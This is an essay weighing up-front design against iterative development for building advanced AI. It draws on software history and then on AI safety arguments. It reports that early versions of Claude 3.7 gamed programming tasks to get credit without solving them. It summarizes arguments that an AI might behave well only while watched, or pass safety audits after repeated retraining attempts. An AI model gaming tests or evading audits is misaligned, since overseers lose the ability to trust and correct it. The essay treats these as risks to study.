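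SDI could not have had any of this. No one could stage a realistic nuclear attack to test it, and a real one would last 30 to 90 minutes, too short a time to find and fix an error. The designers would not know exactly how the enemy's missiles and decoys behaved, and the enemy could change some of them on the day. Parnas concluded that nobody could ever have much confidence that the system would work. He wrote that he could not do the job even with all the resources he wanted.

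Parnas had tried designing carefully in advance. In 1977 two Navy laboratories asked him to rebuild an existing aircraft program using the best academic methods, starting with complete requirements. They expected the project to take two to four years, and it was still going in 1985. Parnas thought the methods worked and were worth using, but found he could make good decisions in advance only when he had already built something similar. On a new problem, designers overlook the difficult choices because they do not yet know what they are. This is probably the most important engineering point against designing a mind from theory, because nobody had built one.

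John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought Parnas's side had exaggerated. In *Statement on SDI* (1985), he wrote that no principle of computer science rules out 10 million or even 100 million correct lines of code. He cited AT&T's telephone switching program, which had nearly 50 million lines and worked. An official at the SDI office told The New York Times (1985) that computer simulation could provide realistic tests.

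McCarthy was right that Parnas had no proof of impossibility. But his example of telephone switches does not help much, because the switches handled real calls every day and their engineers could correct what went wrong. A simulated attack would depend on the same guesses about enemy weapons as the software it was supposed to test. Building in rounds would not have solved the problem either. In the 1970s the company TRW built missile-defence software in five rounds, starting with a version that tracked a single object, but none of those rounds could test the software in a real nuclear war.

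Parnas also distrusted the AI of his day because of how its programs were written. Programmers wrote rules of thumb and added a new rule whenever they found a case that the old ones did not handle. Parnas wrote that this usually produced a program whose behaviour was "poorly understood and hard to predict". He thought good software required trial and error, but also required its builders to understand what they were correcting.

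### Design, build and check together

*Design, Implement and Verify*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong by a user called rwallace, applies these lessons to AI. In it, rwallace argued that AI is software, whatever else it is, and that people who want software to reliably do what they intend have to design, build and check it together, because each activity depends on what they learn from the others.

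This would rule out three popular approaches. Theory alone would fail, because nobody can foresee the problems of a system that does not exist. rwallace asked readers to imagine Charles Babbage and Ada Lovelace, who worked on plans for a mechanical computer in the nineteenth century, trying to deduce Meltdown and Spectre, two security flaws in modern processor chips. A huge blind search, such as training one enormous neural network and hoping it works, would produce either nothing remarkable or something unsafe. Waiting to inspect an opaque system until it was finished would be too late, so the builders would need to work out how to see inside it while they were building it.

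The argument against late inspection relied partly on Rice's theorem, a result about the limits of computation from the early 1950s. The theorem concerns properties of what a program does, such as whether it ever outputs the number 7. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no general procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program has it. Being friendly to humans seems to be such a property, so no test can correctly determine, for every possible AI, whether the AI is friendly.

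One commenter objected that this argument proves too much, because it applies equally to the property of adding two numbers. To show this, the commenter gave a strange adding program. It contains some other program, $T$, and runs $T$ for $a$ steps before it answers:

$$f(a,b) = \begin{cases} a+b-1 & \text{if } T \text{ has stopped by step } a \\ a+b & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This program adds correctly for all inputs only if $T$ runs forever. If $T$ stops at step 1,000,000, the program passes every test in which $a$ is below a million, but it gives 1,000,000 for 1,000,000 + 1. A procedure that could always recognize correct adding programs could also determine whether any given $T$ will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

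The theorem doesn't rule out calculators, because an engineer only has to write one program that adds and whose correctness is easy to see, not classify every conceivable program. A checker can also return "I don't know" for contrived programs. In the original post, rwallace conceded much the same point, writing that programmers avoid the theorem by developing a program along with an understanding of why it works.

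The commenter added that the theorem no longer applies if one considers only programs that fit in the universe. A machine with limited memory must eventually stop or repeat an earlier state, so in principle somebody could follow it until it does. This is correct but of little practical use. If a language model has a vocabulary of 100,000 words, there are $10^{5000}$ different inputs of 1,000 words, far too many to try. Rice's theorem therefore gives little support to either side, because whether people can check a finished AI depends on how much usable structure it has inside, which the theorem does not cover.

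The rest of the dispute was about how far ordinary software is a guide to AI. The commenter pointed out that security researchers regularly work out what hostile programs do without help from the people who wrote them. The commenter added that MIRI had designed an algorithm for reasoning under uncertainty and proved some of its properties without ever programming it, and that evolution had produced human beings by blind search. rwallace replied that evolution had needed resources no human project could have: four billion years, a whole planet, and perhaps a great many other planets where it failed.

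Of the three claims, the one about blind search has held up least well. Companies did run a simple optimization process on enormous neural networks, and they got remarkable results. But they first trained many smaller models, tested them and changed their methods, much as Royce and Brooks would have advised, rather than making one blind attempt. Design, building and testing advanced together, but understanding fell behind. The other half of the prediction, that such a system would lack the safety properties people want, is still in dispute.

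### A 1% plan against a 10% plan

Another reply was that although iteration works far better for ordinary software, this does not settle the matter for AI. When a normal program fails, its makers lose time and money, but if a superhuman AI fails, there may be nobody left to try again. A method that takes twice as long is bad for most programming, but it would be good for AI if it also halved the chance of destroying the world.

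A commenter used invented numbers to illustrate this. Designing everything in advance might have a 1% chance of working, with no disaster before the design is complete. Iteration might have a 10% chance of working if the builders get to finish, but a 95% chance of killing everyone before they do. Its overall chance of success is then

$$(1 - 0.95) \times 0.10 = 0.005$$

or 0.5%, half that of the method that looked ten times worse. The result depends heavily on the chance of an early disaster:

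| Chance of disaster before completion | Iteration succeeds overall | Better choice if advance design has a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% | Advance design |
| 95% | 0.5% | Advance design |
| 90% | 1% | Equal |
| 80% | 2% | Iteration |
| 50% | 5% | Iteration |

Advance design becomes the better choice once the chance of disaster exceeds 90%. More generally, if advance design works with probability $a$ and iteration works with probability $b$ if it avoids disaster, iteration is better whenever the chance of disaster is below $1 - a/b$. People who agree that iteration is ten times more likely to work if it avoids disaster can therefore still disagree about which method to use, because they disagree about how dangerous the intermediate versions are.

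rwallace rejected the 1% figure, replying that the chance that people could deduce a full design before building anything was "zero, to as many decimal places as makes no difference". If $a$ is exactly zero, iteration is the better choice unless it is certain to end in disaster.

The engineering record does not justify putting the chance of designing a mind whole in advance at zero. It shows that experienced teams regularly failed to design large, unfamiliar programs in advance, and that they failed for good reasons. But it includes no serious attempt to derive a mind from a finished theory, and McCarthy's point that no known principle forbids this still holds. A very small chance seems fair. Its exact size matters, because even a 0.1% chance would make advance design the better choice if iteration were more than 99% likely to end in disaster.

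Even if advance design has no chance of working, it doesn't follow that people should iterate. At the commenter's numbers, iterating would mean accepting a 95% chance of extinction for a 0.5% chance of success, and most people would rather not build the system. Some commenters wanted a long pause in AI research, but rwallace argued that a civilization that stopped making progress would sooner or later succumb to something like a nuclear war or a pandemic. The numbers also don't cover what happens in the 99% of cases where advance design fails. Everyone survives if the team notices that its theory is incomplete and stops, but if it runs the program anyway, advance design could be as deadly as iteration.

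By the end, the two sides were closer than one would expect from the numbers. One commenter suggested that both had a valid point, because people could not expect to survive building lots of general AIs while solving the safety problem, but also could not solve it without writing a great deal of code closely related to AI. rwallace agreed that the rounds of development should not include building an actual superhuman AI. The remaining question is how much a team can learn from weaker systems before building one, and the answer depends partly on how suddenly advanced AI would arrive.

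### When trial and error fails

Weaker systems are useful only if their makers notice what is wrong with them. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth describes the normal cycle as trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and trying again. He thinks humanity would probably survive if this cycle worked for AI, so he asks how it could fail. Two well-known ways are a sudden jump in ability, which would require the first powerful system to be right, and an AI that deliberately behaves well while people are watching. He thinks the cycle could also fail in several ordinary ways.

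One difficulty is that the correction process hides problems. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers learn to make the program fail silently. Customers have as much trouble as before, but the executive no longer sees it. Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely, has the same flaw. It fixes some mistakes but also favours mistakes that the raters do not notice. This can happen in a weak model with no intention of deceiving anyone.

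The makers may also not know what to look for. Suppose somebody asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for the garage. The design works perfectly, and people all over the world build it, but nobody thought to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. The AI would have answered truthfully if asked, and testing how well the generator produces power would not have revealed the danger.

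Sometimes the evidence arrives too slowly. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and no short laboratory test would have revealed what decades of widespread exposure did to people's brains. This is the only one of Wentworth's four cases that actually happened, and it is somewhat less bleak than he suggests. Governments did eventually discover the problem and ban leaded petrol, though only after a great deal of harm. Slow feedback prevents correction altogether only if the damage is permanent or comes too fast at the end.

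Lastly, people may correct a system towards something they can measure instead of what they want. A police force can reduce the number of reported crimes by preventing crime or by discouraging people from reporting it. If its managers look only at the number of reports, they will find both methods by trial and error, and the second may be easier. Wentworth takes this point from Christiano, and thinks it is the deepest of the four because people have trouble saying what they want from an AI.

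One objection is that organizations routinely hide problems and chase bad measures, and humanity is still here. Wentworth replies that twentieth-century organizations were not powerful enough to kill everyone by mistake. That may be true, but the same history shows that people often recover from hidden problems once the damage becomes visible. His examples show how iteration can fail, but not how often it would fail for AI or whether the first failures would be small.

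Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* makes a detailed case for relying on correction anyway. It compares AI developers to a child learning to bowl. The child can't aim well, but barriers along the gutters keep the ball on course. Similarly, developers who don't know how to make an AI safe on the first try might still catch and fix their errors.

The proposed procedure begins with an ordinary trained model. Developers adjust it to be helpful and honest, and audit it at several points with many methods, such as examining its internals and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If they see a warning sign, they look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training, change something and try again. They keep monitoring the model after release. Early versions of Claude 3.7, for example, cheated on programming tasks by getting credit without solving the problem, and Anthropic partly corrected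 this by changing the training.

This directly answers the worry about hidden problems, because the developers are supposed to treat the cause and not just train the symptom away. Half a dozen kinds of audit might also find problems that nobody thought to ask about. The essay is less useful for harms that take decades to appear, or for developers who are mistaken about what they want.

It also admits that the audits lose some of their value each time developers use them to decide whether to try again. Suppose, as a simple illustration, that every attempt produces an unsafe model and that each has an independent 1% chance of passing all the audits. After 100 attempts, the chance that at least one has passed is

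$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

and the developers would probably release it. With better audits, which an unsafe model passes only once in 100,000 attempts, even 1,000 rounds would carry a risk of about 1%. Anthropic similarly expects that a full set of excellent audits might survive thousands of rounds, while two or three might fail after a handful.

The plan covers early systems that are about as capable as human experts. A model that reasoned about AI safety much better than people do might get past the audits in ways no human tester had imagined, and existing training methods might stop working on it. Anthropic hopes that by then the earlier systems could do much of the research needed to correct their successors, so it considers it important to catch the errors in those early systems.

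## What does the record of failed software and AI projects show?

Brooks, Gall and others who warned against designing a large system all at once relied mostly on cases they knew. Statistics on failed projects confirm that large software projects sometimes go disastrously wrong, but it is hard to tell from them whether advance design was the reason.

### What the statistics measure

The most famous figures come from the Standish Group, a consulting firm that surveyed 365 computing managers. In 1994 it classed 16% of software projects as successful, 53% as "challenged" and 31% as failed, as Eveleens (2009) recounts in the talk *The rise and fall of the Chaos report figures*. Standish counted a project as successful only if it finished on time, on budget and with every feature first specified. Challenged projects produced a working program but missed at least one of these targets, and failed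 projects were cancelled. Many later papers about a "software crisis" rely on this one study.

In an article with the same title, Eveleens and Verhoef (2010) objected that these definitions measure how well people forecast. If two teams each take 13 months to write the same program, the team that promised it in 12 months counts as challenged and the team that promised it in 18 counts as a success, so managers can raise their score by padding their estimates. Eveleens and Verhoef applied the definitions to their own collection of 5,457 forecasts from 1,211 projects, and the results bore no relation to how the projects had gone. They called the Standish averages meaningless because they mix optimistic and pessimistic forecasts, and nobody knows how large either bias is.

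The definitions are especially hard on honest forecasters. Imagine a team whose estimates of cost, time and features are each as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. If the three errors are independent, the team meets all its targets with probability

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^3 = 0.125$$

or 12.5% of the time, which is worse than the 16% that alarmed so many people. Real errors tend to go together, so the true figure would be higher, but it could not exceed 50%. The criticism has less force against the 31% of projects that somebody cancelled, although companies also cancel projects for sensible reasons, such as a change in what their customers want.

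Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011), in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think*, found that 1,471 IT projects exceeded their budgets by an average of 27%. One project in six was what they call a "black swan", with an average cost overrun of 200% and a schedule overrun of almost 70%. Those projects alone add about 33 percentage points to the overall average, so the other five-sixths must have finished roughly 8% under budget on average. At the clothing company Levi Strauss, a $5 million computer project led to a loss of almost $200 million.

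A later, larger study by Flyvbjerg and colleagues compared the cost risk of 11,011 projects of 23 types, from roads to nuclear power, according to Percival's *When IT Projects Go Wild*. Of these, 5,360 were IT projects. IT again looked good at first but stood out for its risk. Overruns are measured against a forecast, so an optimistic forecast can inflate them, but a slightly optimistic estimate usually doesn't explain on its own why a project cost three times its budget.

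None of these averages separates projects designed in advance from projects built in rounds. In 2015 Standish published a comparison that classed 39% of agile projects (built in short rounds) as successful, against 11% of waterfall projects (designed in advance). Among large projects the figures were 18% and 3%. This is only weak evidence for iteration, because managers choose the method and may keep waterfall for work with strict regulations and fixed contracts, which would be difficult under any method. A team that works in short rounds can also drop features to meet its deadline.

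### Two government projects that collapsed

Individual cases give a better idea of what goes wrong. In 2001 the FBI hired the contractor SAIC to put a web interface on its old software for managing investigations. After the September 11 attacks, the FBI asked for a completely new system instead, the Virtual Case File.

Goldstein's *Who Killed the Virtual Case File?* describes a failed FBI software project. The contractor, SAIC, had 22 months to build the Virtual Case File, and the requirements ran to 800 pages. The FBI planned to introduce it in a "flash cutover". Agents would log off the old system on a Friday and log on to the new one on Monday, with no way back if it failed. To save time, SAIC split its programmers into eight teams that worked in parallel, but then could not combine their code. The FBI rejected the first version in December 2003 because it didn't work. In 2005 it scrapped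 the project, including 700,000 lines of code, after spending $170 million.

The Niskanen Center's *Sentinel or the case of the high price of technical delivery risk* blames a rigid waterfall process. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Management of the Trilogy Information Technology Modernization* (2005) partly disagrees. It lists poorly defined requirements that kept changing, unrealistic schedules and a lack of continuity among managers. The FBI also had no overall plan of how its computer systems fitted together. The auditors advised it to freeze the critical requirements before hiring anyone else, so they thought the FBI had settled too little in advance. Both diagnoses can be correct, because an 800-page document can commit a team to a great deal and still leave the important questions open.

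The FBI planned the replacement, Sentinel, in phases. Redmond Channel Partner's *FBI Computer Project May Hit $500 Million* (2006) reported the inspector general's warning that the bureau might repeat its mistakes, and to a large extent it did. By August 2010 it had spent about $405 million of a $451 million budget and finished only two of the four phases. It then took over the work from its contractor, cut the team drastically and had it deliver in much shorter rounds. Agents began using Sentinel in July 2012. This is about the fairest comparison of the two methods in these stories, since the organization and the purpose stayed the same. But the last team could build on the finished phases and knew far more than SAIC had about what agents needed.

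The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lost much more money on its Advanced Automation System, which was supposed to replace air traffic controllers' computers and workstations across the United States. IBM won the main contract in 1988. The specification allowed the most critical functions about three seconds of downtime a year. Controllers tracked flights on strips of paper, and the FAA kept changing its mind about how a screen should replace them. By 1994 the estimated cost had risen from $2.5 billion to $7.6 billion, and the system was years late. The FAA cancelled most of it after spending about $2.6 billion, including roughly $1.5 billion on work the agency could not use.

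The FAA had divided its new air traffic control system into five parts and put the first into service, though people often cite the project as a failure of building everything in one step. The project broke down on the second part, the controllers' new workstations, which required a huge piece of software that had to be extremely reliable before anyone could guide a real aircraft with it. Dividing a project into phases helps less when one phase contains most of the difficulty.

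Both agencies were trying to automate work their own staff had done for decades, yet they could not say precisely what they wanted. Specifying a mind would be harder, because nobody can describe in detail how people think.

### Two attempts to build general ability

Large AI projects have failed too. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry started the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort that cost about $400 million. Its leaders believed that reasoning consists largely of drawing logical conclusions from stored facts, so they planned computers with many processors to run programs written in formal logic. The machines were supposed to converse with people, interpret pictures and translate between languages with 90% accuracy, using a vocabulary of 100,000 words.

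By 1992 the researchers had built working machines with hundreds of processors and a programming language to run on them. The hardware performed logical inference quickly, but it did not hold conversations or translate as the planners had hoped. The ministry gave the software away, and few customers wanted a special machine for logic because ordinary processors had become so fast and cheap.

Cyc, the project that Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about, was partly an American response to the Japanese one. Lenat started it in 1984 at a research consortium in Texas. He thought ordinary programs broke down so easily because they lacked common sense, such as the knowledge that people stay dead after they die. He planned for his staff to enter this knowledge by hand until the system had enough to learn the rest by itself from books.

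That point never came. Over about four decades, Lenat's team entered tens of millions of statements, which took roughly $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work. Cyc found some specialized uses, such as helping hospital researchers search patient records, but it did not become a general intelligence. Language models later acquired much of the same common sense from ordinary text instead of hand-entered rules.

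Both projects proceeded in steps, so neither is a good example of all-at-once design failing. The Japanese researchers worked in three stages and built prototype machines in the process. Cyc's staff added statements, tested the system and corrected it for decades, which makes Cyc one of the longest-running iterative projects in the history of AI. The two projects are better evidence that intelligence is very hard to write down by hand, because in both, people decided how to represent knowledge and how the machine should reason about it.

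This still counts against the seed AI, because Yudkowsky wanted its design to be readable and expected people to write the first version. But he had rejected Cyc's approach, and nobody ever built the system he described, so his institute's plan was not among the attempts that failed.

### How much can repeated failure rule out?

Suppose the record persuades us that any one attempt to design an advanced AI whole has only a 1% chance of success. Many groups could try, and only one of them would have to succeed. If $p$ is the chance for each attempt and $n$ is the number of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

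$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If $n = 50$ independent projects each have a probability $p = 0.01$ of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 39%. So even when 99% of projects fail, there can be a substantial chance that one eventually succeeds.

The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that projects fail independently. Payroll software projects fail for mostly separate reasons, such as a bad manager or a lost contract. But fifty teams trying to derive a mind from theory all assume that people can understand intelligence well enough to write it down, and if that assumption is wrong, all of them will fail.

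For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that the approach is sound, in which case each attempt has a 10% chance of working, and a 90% chance that it is hopeless. A single attempt still has a 1% chance overall. But the chance that at least one of fifty works is now

$$0.1 \times (1 - 0.9^{50}) \approx 0.10$$

The answer for fifty attempts can be anywhere from 1% to about 39%, depending on how much the attempts have in common:

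| Assumption (each attempt has a 1% chance) | Chance that at least one of 50 succeeds |
|---|---|
| All attempts are independent | 39% |
| 10% chance that the approach is sound, then 10% per attempt | 10% |
| All attempts succeed or fail together | 1% |

The assumption also determines how much people should learn from failure. If the attempts are independent and each is known to have a 1% chance of success, fifty failures don't change the odds for the next one. Under the assumptions in the second row of the table, fifty failures would cut the chance that the approach is sound from 10% to about 0.06%. That would nearly rule the approach out, but only if there had been fifty serious attempts. A handful of projects have tried to build general intelligence by hand, and hardly any of them tried to work out a complete design first.

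Attempts can also become more likely to succeed over time, because later teams learn from earlier ones and have better tools. But this is a problem for anyone who uses the formula to argue for all-at-once design. If each team studies why the last one failed, the series of attempts is itself a kind of iteration, even if every team writes a complete plan.

Failure rates are just as much of a problem for step-by-step development. Cyc grew in small steps and never reached its goal. Sentinel's first contractor worked in phases and nearly exhausted the budget. Nearly every ambitious AI project, whatever its method, failed before the first successes. Before about 2012, someone could have concluded from decades of disappointing neural networks, all built by trial and error, that this approach would never work either.

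### Large rewrites in 2026

Some kinds of project that used to fail have recently become much easier. In 2000 the programmer Joel Spolsky called rewriting a program from scratch the "single worst strategic mistake" a software company could make (quoted in Engineer's Codex, *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, 2026). Old code often looks messy because it contains years of small fixes, and a team that starts again loses those fixes and has to rediscover the same bugs. A rewrite also used to stop other work for a year or more.

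In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used an unreleased version of Anthropic's model Claude to rewrite Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, in 11 days. The rewrite converted 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many common memory errors. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. The AI work would have cost around $165,000 at list prices. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun.

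He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns from Zig into Rust, and tried the procedure on three files before applying it to all 1,448. Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked at once. For each piece of code, one copy wrote the translation and at least two others looked for bugs in it, without seeing the first copy's reasoning. The copies finished writing the code in about two days, but none of it compiled, and fixing some 1,600 compiler errors took another twelve hours or so, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*.

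Most of the remaining time went on tests. Bun had about 60,000 of them, which made more than a million checks. The team had written them in TypeScript, so they worked on both the old program and the new one. Two days after the first full run, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new code once every test passed on every platform, without skipping or deleting any.

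GitHub took a more gradual route when it moved the software that runs its Copilot coding agent from TypeScript to Rust. The work took about three and a half months and produced more than 800,000 lines of code. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the engineers replaced one component at a time, in 128 batches of changes, and kept releasing new versions throughout. Stephen Toub, who led the work, put the AI bill at about $120,000 and thought the rewrite would once have taken a whole team a year or two. His *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) describes a rewrite of this size as unaffordable before AI agents.

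These projects were fast largely because the old program served as the specification. Nobody had to decide what Bun should do in a strange case, because they could run the old version and see. When a developer used AI to port part of the web browser Ladybird, he required the old and new versions to produce byte-for-byte identical output. The port came to 25,000 lines and took two weeks (Willison, 2026). An agent that gets feedback this clear can make thousands of mistakes and correct them without asking a person. Good tests also preserve the lessons of old bugs, which answers much of Spolsky's objection.

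The tests did not catch every fault. Sumner lists 19 that the new version of Bun introduced, all of which his team later fixed. Several came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, the Zig code performed a necessary step inside a check. Rust removes that kind of check from the version users run, so the step was lost there, while the programmers' test version still worked.

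In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, Van Deursen calls it dangerously naive to think that a few engineers with AI can modernize millions of lines of code in months. He was responding to a Microsoft job advertisement that set a goal of a million lines per engineer per month. Sumner has since worked at about that speed, but Van Deursen's warning is still reasonable for old systems in banks and governments, many of which lack tests like Bun's.

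A new design has no old version to compare with. If the builders don't yet know how a program should behave, they can't write a complete set of tests, and they have to find out by trying things. AI agents can also do this. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes three engineers who directed agents to build a product from an empty repository and had about a million lines of code after five months. They made roughly 1,500 small changes, iterating quickly rather than carrying out a finished plan that worked the first time. Sumner also iterated on Bun, even though he replaced the whole program at once.

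These rewrites therefore weaken the argument that a project must fail because it is large, but they don't revive the idea of designing a mind in advance. They also make attempts much cheaper, which increases $n$ in the formula above. An AI rewriting its own software would be in a similar position to Sumner's agents as long as it wanted a faster program with the same behaviour. If it wanted to become more intelligent, it would have no smarter version of itself to check its answers against, and would need another way to measure improvement.

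*GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) reports that no human read all 800,000 lines of the new code, though programmers had long taken such reading for granted. Anyone at GitHub could open a file and work out what it does, but for much of the program the company relies on tests and reviews to check that it works.

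## Why does step-by-step development leave internals that nobody understands?

Step-by-step development often leaves people knowing less about a system than GitHub's engineers know about the new Copilot code, which they can at least read one file at a time. This happens with old software because people keep changing it after those who understood it have left. It also happens with trained networks because nobody chose their internals.

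### Programs that outlive their programmers

Good documentation does not guarantee that people will understand a program. *Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) describes a team that wanted to extend another team's compiler to handle a slightly larger language. The newcomers had the full program text, written discussions of the design, and advice from the original programmers. Even so, several of their main proposals ignored existing features of the compiler that the documents discussed at length. Their patches would have ruined the simplicity of the design. The original programmers saw this instantly and suggested simple changes that used the existing structure.

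Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without any such advice. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but so many additions of different kinds surrounded it that it was no longer useful.

Naur concluded that the main product of programming is a "theory" in the programmers' heads, and that the program text is secondary. Someone who has the theory can explain what each part of the program corresponds to in the world, why it is written that way, and how best to change it. He thought nobody could write all of this down, because it includes noticing that a new demand resembles something the program already does. In his terms, a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. It may keep running for years, and people discover it is dead only when they ask for a change and nobody knows how to make it properly.

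He called it "strictly impossible" to recover the theory from documents alone, and advised new teams to throw a dead program away and start over. His evidence, a few cases that he or his colleagues had seen, doesn't support a claim that strong. He also allowed that a new team might, with great effort, build its own theory, though it might not match the original.

Lehman, in *Laws of Software Evolution Revisited*, reports a similar decay in OS/360, the IBM operating system whose development Brooks had managed. Lehman's first law is that a program doing a real-world job must keep changing or become less satisfactory. His second is that its complexity increases as it changes, unless somebody works to reduce it. Each change can make more parts depend on each other. If any of $n$ parts might affect any other, there are

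$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs to worry about, which is 45 pairs for 10 parts and 4,950 for 100. A good design keeps most of those pairs separate, and hurried changes connect them. A team that spends time tidying has less time for new features, while a team that doesn't tidy finds each new feature harder to add, so growth slows either way.

Critics objected that these were habits of programmers at one company, not laws. Lehman answered that data from other sources had not contradicted them. But he admitted that he had studied only about five systems, with some twenty data points at best, and that he had chosen the word "law" partly by intuition.

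Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worried about institutions depending on such programs. *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum, 1972) contrasted them with Mathlab, a program that did applied mathematics by methods taken from explicit theories. A user who disliked one of Mathlab's answers could look for a bug or dispute the theory. The systems that selected bombing targets in Vietnam were not based on a theory. Teams had assembled them piecemeal over many years, and most of the original programmers had left by the time anyone used the results. The military was therefore making decisions by rules that nobody knew explicitly or could safely change, because any large change was likely to break the whole system.

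He quoted a 1960 warning by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. People might eventually be able to understand any machine, Wiener wrote, but only long after it had finished its task, when their criticism would no longer matter.

Weizenbaum (1976), in *Science and the Compulsive Programmer*, explains how patching produces programs that nobody understands. When part of a large program fails, a programmer who has no theory of how the whole works keeps patching until the visible trouble goes away. The program becomes a "more or less chaotic aggregate of subsystems", and people have to experiment to discover how these affect each other. Researchers now study trained networks in much the same way, but a network's weights, unlike the patches in an old program, were never written by someone who knew what they were for.

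### Turing's forecast

Alan Turing anticipated this problem before anyone had trained a useful neural network. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) guessed that a machine would need at most about a billion binary digits of storage to pass for a person in written conversation. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day. Sixty people working at his pace would need fifty years to write a billion, even if they discarded nothing, so he wanted a faster method.

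Turing proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it. The experimenter would try one design, see how well it learned, and then try another. He compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. Rewards and punishments could be part of the teaching, but they carry little information, so the machine would also need to take instructions in some language.

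Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the programmer tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. He also thought a program's outputs could reveal little about how it worked. He had written a small program that answered one sixteen-digit number with another, and he defied anyone to predict from its replies how it would answer a new number.

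Turing was too hopeful in expecting the experimenter to trace a weakness to its cause and think of a suitable change, and so improve the machine faster than evolution could. Modern training is fast instead because calculus gives a useful direction in which to adjust every weight at once, so developers can correct an error without learning what caused it.

### A filter people can read and a network they can't

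Learning from data doesn't have to produce unreadable internals. Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, describes an email filter that learned from about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones. For each word, the filter counts how often it appears in the spam, $b$, and in the legitimate mail, $g$. With equal numbers of messages, the chance that an email containing the word is spam comes to

$$p = \frac{b}{b + 2g}$$

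The programmer, Paul Graham, doubled $g$ because losing a real email is worse than receiving spam. A word that appeared 40 times in spam and twice in legitimate mail would score 40/(40 + 4), or about 0.91. He also kept every score between 0.01 and 0.99.

For a new email, the filter takes the fifteen words whose scores are furthest from a neutral 0.5 and combines them:

$$P = \frac{p_1 p_2 \cdots p_{15}}{p_1 p_2 \cdots p_{15} + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_{15})}$$

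The filter treats any email that scores above 0.9 as spam. One email that Graham analysed contained "madam" and "promotion", which each scored 0.99, but also innocent words such as "shortest" (0.05) and "sorry" (0.08). The total was 0.9027, so the filter only just caught it. Graham noticed that the filter had counted "enter" (0.91) as evidence of spam by mistake. The word usually appeared in instructions for unsubscribing, but here its meaning was innocent. If he had reset its score to 0.5, the total would have dropped to about 0.49 and the spam would have got through.

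Nobody chose the filter's scores, and some surprised Graham. The code for bright red text was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic word. But each score's meaning can be stated in one sentence, and that meaning stays the same when the filter becomes more detailed. *Better Bayesian Filtering* describes a later version that scores words separately according to where they appear, so "free" scores 0.98 in the subject line and 0.65 in the body.

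A neural network works differently, even a very small one. Suppose its inputs are 1 or 0, depending on whether an email contains "free" and "meeting", and it has two units in the middle:

$$A = \max(0,\ \text{free} - \text{meeting}), \qquad B = \max(0,\ \text{free} + \text{meeting} - 1)$$

The spam score is $2A - B$.

| Words in the email | A | B | Spam score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
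| "free" | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| "meeting" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The weight from "free" to each unit is 1, but nobody can tell from that number how suspicious "free" is, because its effect depends on the rest of the email. Adding the word to an empty email raises the score by 2, while adding it to an email about a meeting lowers the score by 1. The size of a weight is also partly arbitrary. Multiplying both weights going into $A$ by ten and changing the weight coming out of it from 2 to 0.2 would leave every email's score unchanged.

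A patient reader can still work out that $A$ detects "free" without "meeting", but nobody could work through a large language model one weight at a time. Researchers can now recover some of the patterns spread across its neurons, but a weight still has no meaning by itself.

Training doesn't prevent this, because the error it reduces depends only on the network's outputs. If an easily understood network and an incomprehensible one make the same predictions, they have the same error. Many arrangements of weights give nearly the same outputs, so it would be a coincidence if training found one that people could understand. To make a network more readable, developers have to add a constraint deliberately, as the OpenAI team did by forcing most of its model's weights to zero.

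### The bitter lesson

Developers have rarely thought readable internals worth a loss in performance, and *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) gives a reason. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that can use more and more computation have repeatedly beaten systems built on human knowledge of a subject.

In chess, most researchers had tried to use what people know about the game, and they were dismayed when a machine that relied on massive search beat the world champion in 1997. The same thing happened in Go about twenty years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, some entrants programmed in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and lost to statistical methods that did far more calculation. In computer vision, neural networks replaced programs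 that researchers had written to look for edges and simple shapes.

The mistake is tempting because human knowledge does help at first. Suppose that building it in is worth as much as a tenfold increase in computation, but makes the system too complicated to benefit from any more. If the price of computation halves every two years, a general method with the same budget catches up in

$$2 \log_2 10 \approx 6.6 \text{ years}$$

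and then pulls ahead. A researcher whose project lasts three years never sees this happen.

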